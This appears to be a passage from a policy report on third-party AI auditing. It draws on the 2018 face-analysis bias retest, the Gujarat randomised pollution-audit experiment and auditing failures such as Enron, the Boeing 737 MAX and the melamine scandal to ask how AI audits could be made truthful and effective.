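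The main weakness is the lack of 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which may have been improving too. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% in 2018, so to have improved by even 17.7 points, it would have needed a rate of about 49% the year before, about the same as guessing by coin toss. Kairos would have needed a rate of about 40%, which is less implausible but still higher than the rate of any of the three named companies. The named companies therefore probably improved more, although Buolamwini and Gebru hadn't chosen them at random.

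Publicity is a plausible reason that companies in the study acted on its findings. The study compared rivals on the same photographs, so a company that did nothing risked looking both biased and worse than its competitors. But publicity can't fully explain IBM's response. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results and only two weeks after the companies' names became public, so it must have started work earlier, perhaps because it knew that publication was coming. Kairos also complicates the comparison with companies outside the study. It wasn't audited but had responded publicly to the study, so it knew about the problem and still had a large gap.

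The retest also shows why the auditor should test the repaired system. IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, which left out many hard cases. Both figures could be correct, but only the 17% can be compared with the original finding.

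An audit that leads companies to make their gender-guessing software more accurate doesn't necessarily make their other face software fairer. In 2019, a US government study tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

Better accuracy also didn't settle whether anyone should sell these products. In June 2020, during protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until there was a federal law. Microsoft later withdrew the gender feature itself, closing it to new customers from 21 June 2022 along with features that guessed age and emotion, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for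 facial recognition*. It cited the danger that people would use such guesses to stereotype or discriminate. A lower error rate doesn't remove that danger, and the 2018 test had no criterion for it.

### Private repair, publicity, customers and law

Developers have made private repairs quickly when they agreed that something was broken. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a user's account, for example, harms the company as well as its users. But none of the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic described required them to give up a product, so the repairs are little evidence of what a developer would do if an evaluator recommended cancelling a profitable release.

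The face-analysis companies also had an easy decision, because correcting the bias made their products more accurate overall. Developers would have less reason to act on many AI safety findings. If a stricter biology filter blocks 1% more dangerous requests but also turns away thousands of students, the developer loses customers by adopting it. Publicity might still persuade the developer to act, but only if the auditor can publish the finding. New York's employers controlled publication of their own hiring audits, and they mostly published favourable ratios or nothing.

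Publicity may have worked in 2018 partly because software developers who bought face analysis could move to a rival, though Raji and Buolamwini didn't measure whether any did. Customers are likely to press hardest about harm to themselves. A bank would demand a fix if an AI agent leaked its passwords, but it has less reason to change supplier over the risk that the same model might help a stranger make a weapon.

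Legal requirements can make developers act on audit findings they would rather ignore, though so far the changes have been more visible in documents than in products. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. It also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but anyone can check whether the frameworks include numerical thresholds.

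Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to ensure they improve safety. But platforms in Europe may refuse a recommendation if they give reasons, and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a lax one. Law is the most promising of the four routes for findings that are expensive to act on, but it has the least evidence behind it, because only one of the 211 adverse findings in the Belfer Center study led to binding action.

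### How to measure the effect of compulsory audits

The audits due in Illinois from 2028 could provide much better evidence if somebody plans a study before the audits start. Comparing audited developers with unaudited ones would reveal little, because the law covers only a handful of companies, and the companies below its threshold are smaller and have different models. A simple before-and-after comparison would also mislead, because developers replace their models every few months and other laws are changing too.

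A better study would compare findings within the same companies. Suppose auditors find 40 minor faults at each of five developers, or 200 in all. They report a random half immediately and the other half three months later, retesting all 200 just before they send the second batch. If the developers have fixed 70 of the 100 reported faults and 25 of the 100 unreported ones, then about 25% would have been fixed anyway, and reporting raised the share fixed by 45 percentage points. If the faults are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that increase is about 33 to 57 points.

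Auditors would have to report dangerous faults immediately and leave them out of the comparison, so the result would apply only to less dangerous faults. They should also randomise groups of similar faults instead of single faults. Otherwise, a developer that repairs one reported gap in a filter may also close several unreported gaps, and the study will underestimate the effect of reporting.

This design measures the effect of telling a developer about a fault. To measure the effect of legal pressure, auditors could report every fault to the developer straight away and also send a random half to the state's attorney general. Any difference in repairs between the two halves would come from the attorney general's involvement. The auditors would need the state's agreement, and they could use only faults small enough that the law doesn't require them in the audit report.

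Each retest should use the original criterion, to avoid the problem with IBM's figures, and should cover the model with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that outsiders mostly test the protected version. If a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers falls from 8% to 2% but the unprotected model still gives them 60% of the time, the developer has improved its safeguards. If the unprotected model's rate has also fallen, the developer may have changed the model's training, or replaced it with a different model for unrelated reasons.

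None of this would measure what developers do before an auditor arrives. Apollo Research suggests that a company expecting an audit may become more careful, in which case the audit could work well and produce few findings. To estimate that effect, an auditor could pick half of a developer's low-risk commitments at random, announce a year ahead that it will examine those closely, and then check both halves. If the developer kept 95% of the announced commitments and 80% of the others, the difference would reflect how much it had prepared for the audit. The 80% rate would better indicate how it behaves when it doesn't expect scrutiny.

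## What audits have changed in other industries

Researchers have run randomised studies of audits in factories and other workplaces, but nobody has yet run one on AI audits. In the most useful of these studies, economists in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, then measured the effect on pollution.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. Before the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

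The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while taking the required measurements at a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them. The pollution board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished because the board did nothing with the results.

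Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random half (233) got a new kind of audit, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new audits differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
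2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically ten days after the original visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

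Towards the end, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of factories with the old audits, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors had reported in the two groups.

| | Old audits | New audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| The same readings when engineers repeated them | 19% | 14% |
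| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of particle readings were legal, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat readings didn't, which rules out the innocent explanation that factories were cleaning up only as much as the law required.

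The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the factories it audited under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

The factories with new audits responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Readings for one common measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations in that measure would be about 61 milligrams per litre, a large reduction that would still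 leave the average factory at more than four times the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% fall in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group contributed to it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, since the same factories had long records of violations.

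### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, a year before accuracy affected their pay, so the first three changes probably had an effect on their own. Reported pollution then jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. The repeat readings may also have mattered by themselves, because auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at factories with the old audits too.

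Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If factories still choose their auditors, a firm known for leniency will keep winning business, no matter how often someone checks its work. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take the higher fee and still invent numbers. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has to skip measurements, whoever appointed it.

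Factories also risked punishment if an audit reported their pollution accurately. In the year before the experiment, the pollution board had cut off the power or water of about a tenth of them at least once. Factories at more than 10 times the limit received a closure warning or a disconnection in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for those between 1 and 1.5 times the limit. Almost all of the pollution cuts came from the dirtiest factories. The audits gave the regulator accurate information, and factories cut pollution where they expected the regulator to act on it.

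The economists roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they call this estimate far from definitive. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software that prevents both auditors and the regulator from choosing who audits whom. J-PAL reports no measurements of the audits' honesty since then, and Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade if the people doing the repeat readings began to collude with auditors. India's 2025 national audit rules also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

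### Why more inspections did less

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on inspections by the pollution board's own staff. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of factories and required the board to choose the targets of the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

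Assigning auditors at random helped in the audit experiment because factories had been choosing auditors who would give them favourable reports. In the inspection experiment, choosing factories at random hurt because inspectors were already choosing fairly well. When the choice was theirs, they visited half the factories less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the board targets reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

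The board's penalties explain much of the rest. Inspectors seldom do anything that costs the owner money when a factory is slightly over the limit, so most of the extra visits carried little threat. The new audits covered the dirtiest factories as well as the others and made it harder for them to hide their pollution. In both studies, the regulator lacked good information. Even when the board chose which factories to target, it had a poor idea of who was polluting, and the economists conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

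*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no harm to sales, credit ratings, wages, employment or the companies' survival.

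The Californian study compared an inspection with no inspection, while the Gujarat study compared more inspections with fewer at factories the board already knew. A first inspection may do more good than an additional one. Employers also gain from preventing injuries because their compensation costs fall, whereas most of the harm from a factory's pollution falls on others downstream. Neither study tested these explanations, but if the first inspection matters most, a developer's first serious audit could do more good than later ones.

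### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

American financial auditing has a check similar to Gujarat's repeat readings. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a regulator, the PCAOB, to oversee the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB decides which firms may audit these companies, inspects their work and can fine them.

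Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, but they also report that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised audit firms for inattention to detail and a box-ticking approach that risks missing systemic problems. The inspections are valuable because they find poor work that clients and investors had not noticed, but the firms still produce some poor work after two decades of inspection. This record can't show how bad the audits would have been without the PCAOB, because it covers every auditor of a public company in the United States and leaves no comparison group like Gujarat's.

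The reasoning behind the Gujarat reform suggests that inspecting auditors might not be enough while clients still choose and pay them. Congress restricted the consulting that audit firms could sell to their audit clients, but left the client to choose and pay its auditor. It didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of the idea. An American audit firm therefore faces repeat checks but still depends on pleasing its clients. The Gujarat experiment added repeat checks and removed that dependence at the same time.

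Credit ratings provide more direct evidence about fees. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Rating agencies are few, large and well known, so having a valuable reputation evidently doesn't remove the pressure that fees create.

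### Three failures and what failed in each

Arthur Andersen failed as Enron's auditor even though it had professional standards, trained staff and access to the accounts. According to Brundage and colleagues, it earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and another $27 million for consulting, and was in a position to audit work it had helped to design. A better accounting rule would have done little to help, because the firm stood to lose $52 million in fees.

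The checker also failed in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated more and more of its work to Boeing, until the company was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees had the job of representing the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. Managers often overruled the experts who did speak up. Congress later limited self-certification of critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

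The surveys are the most useful part of this case for AI auditors. A regulator that had asked for them every year would have had a warning in figures that it could read without understanding flight software. An auditor of an AI developer could ask its safety staff to answer the same two questions anonymously.

In China's 2008 milk scandal, the test itself was at fault. A producer sold baby formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical, and thousands of babies went to hospital. The standard test for protein in milk measured nitrogen, and melamine contains a lot of nitrogen, so watered-down milk with melamine in it could pass. An honest laboratory would have reported the same result. A more independent auditor does not fix a benchmark that a supplier can meet without providing what the benchmark is meant to measure.

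A second test that works differently protects against this. Brundage and colleagues describe how functioning food safety systems test milk at the farm, at the processing plant and through random government samples, using different methods at each stage. Testing a model with new prompts serves the same purpose when its developer has tuned it to a well-known test set.

Gujarat's old audits had a sound benchmark, since the legal limits were clear and anyone with the right equipment could check compliance. The auditors and the follow-up failed. The board hardly read the reports, so auditors had no reason to write honest ones.

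### Do the conditions hold for AI?

The Gujarat reform worked with outcomes an engineer could measure, fixed limits, hundreds of similar factories, and frequent repeat checks. AI developers meet some of these conditions.

**Measurable outcomes.** In Gujarat, two technicians with the same equipment would get similar readings, so a large gap was a sign of a false report. Some AI criteria are nearly as definite. A second team can check whether a test took place before a release, whether a security flaw still works, or how many of 1,000 stored requests a filter blocks. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities use different threat models and scoring rules, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and often don't state what counts as a pass. If two teams disagree about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, neither has necessarily been careless or dishonest. And nobody can count catastrophes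 the way Levine and colleagues counted injuries. Auditors can therefore measure narrow criteria but not the overall level of risk, which is what the public most wants to know about.

**Stable standards.** In the Gujarat experiment, the limit for airborne particles stayed at 150 milligrams per cubic metre throughout. AI developers can rewrite their own frameworks, and they change their models even more often. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which makes the earlier results useless, and that outsiders have little ability to tell when this happens. If a second team checked an AI model ten days after the first, as in Gujarat, it might be testing a different product.

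An AI audit could be rechecked more reliably than the engineers in Gujarat could recheck smoke readings. Nobody can go back and measure past smoke, but a developer can store an exact copy of the model, its filters and its settings. If the law or the audit contract required developers to keep that copy for a year, a second team could repeat the original test under almost identical conditions. The result would apply only to the stored version, so the auditor would still need to find out how much the current version differed from it.

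AI doesn't meet the condition of having **many similar firms**. The Gujarat experiment had 473 factories, about nine in ten of them in textiles, and between 34 and 42 audit firms each year. Six companies signed the White House accord. With so few developers, researchers would learn little from randomly assigning half of them to a new kind of audit. Ranking auditors against one another to set their pay would be just as hard, since with four audit firms the "least accurate quarter" would be a single firm. The payer could instead set a fixed standard, such as a bonus for any auditor whose results match the repeat tests within a stated margin.

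The small number of firms is less of a problem for random assignment. Its main benefit is that auditors can't attract clients by being lenient, and that holds for four auditors as well as for 40, provided all four are competent. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's affairs, as it does in finance. The same surely applies to a company with thousands of staff and dozens of unreleased models. With so few developers, a regulator doesn't have to choose which ones to visit, but it still has to choose which models, servers and internal uses to examine. The inspection experiment suggests that examiners should make most of those choices by following their suspicions rather than at random.

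Collusion is more likely in a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier AI for safety have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Many of these people know one another, and someone who checks a colleague's work one year may have their own checked by that colleague the next. In Gujarat, the engineers who checked the auditors' work came from colleges that were never allowed to audit the factories in the study. The closest equivalent to those colleges in AI is government institutes.

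Repeated re-checks would transfer well to AI audits. If an auditor reports 50 test results, five of them invented, and a second team repeats ten of the 50 at random, the team has a 69% chance of repeating at least one invented result. An auditor who expected to lose the right to practise if caught would find that risk not worth taking. The repeat tests would cost a fraction of the original audit because the methods and questions would already exist.

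Surprise checks are harder to arrange for an unreleased AI model than for a factory. The engineers in Gujarat could turn up at a factory and sample its waste water, but an outside team needs the developer to provide access to the model. The developer would have to grant that access in advance, for any date in the year, so that it couldn't tell which results the second team was about to repeat.

### Who pays, and what happens after a bad report

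Illinois and the White House accord both let the developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. Illinois adds rules on competence and financial ties, and the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. Gujarat had required qualifications and rotation, and had threatened auditors with decertification, for more than a decade before the experiment, but 29% of readings were still falsely reported as legal. This doesn't mean AI auditors are inventing results, and many of them have strong professional or moral reasons to be honest. Their reports also get far more public attention than reports on a dye works' waste water. But Gujarat's experience is a reason to doubt that such rules are enough while the auditor's next contract depends on the client.

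Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one because there is so little evidence on how well they work. An insurer has a financial interest in knowing the true risk, but would care mainly about losses it had agreed to cover. A central fund is closest to what Gujarat tested, but even a compulsory one may not reach everyone. About 30% of the factories in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit report in a given year, although they could be closed for not filing.

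An audit's price can also suggest that something is wrong before anyone reads the report, as a fee below the cost of the measurements did in Gujarat. Readers could draw a similar conclusion if a developer announced a thorough audit by 20 specialists over six months but had paid only $200,000 for it. Neither Illinois nor the accord requires anyone to publish the fee.

AI regulation differs most from Gujarat's in what happens after a bad audit. In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up were the ones that risked losing their electricity. An AI developer with an unfavourable audit risks embarrassment, perhaps a lawsuit, and in Illinois a fine if it has broken its own framework. The Belfer Center found a low rate of documented responses, which is about what the Gujarat experiment would suggest where penalties are rare. Random assignment and repeat checks could make AI audits more truthful within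 a year or two. To get developers to fix the problems that audits find, as some of Gujarat's factories did, a regulator would also have to penalize those that ignore the worst findings.
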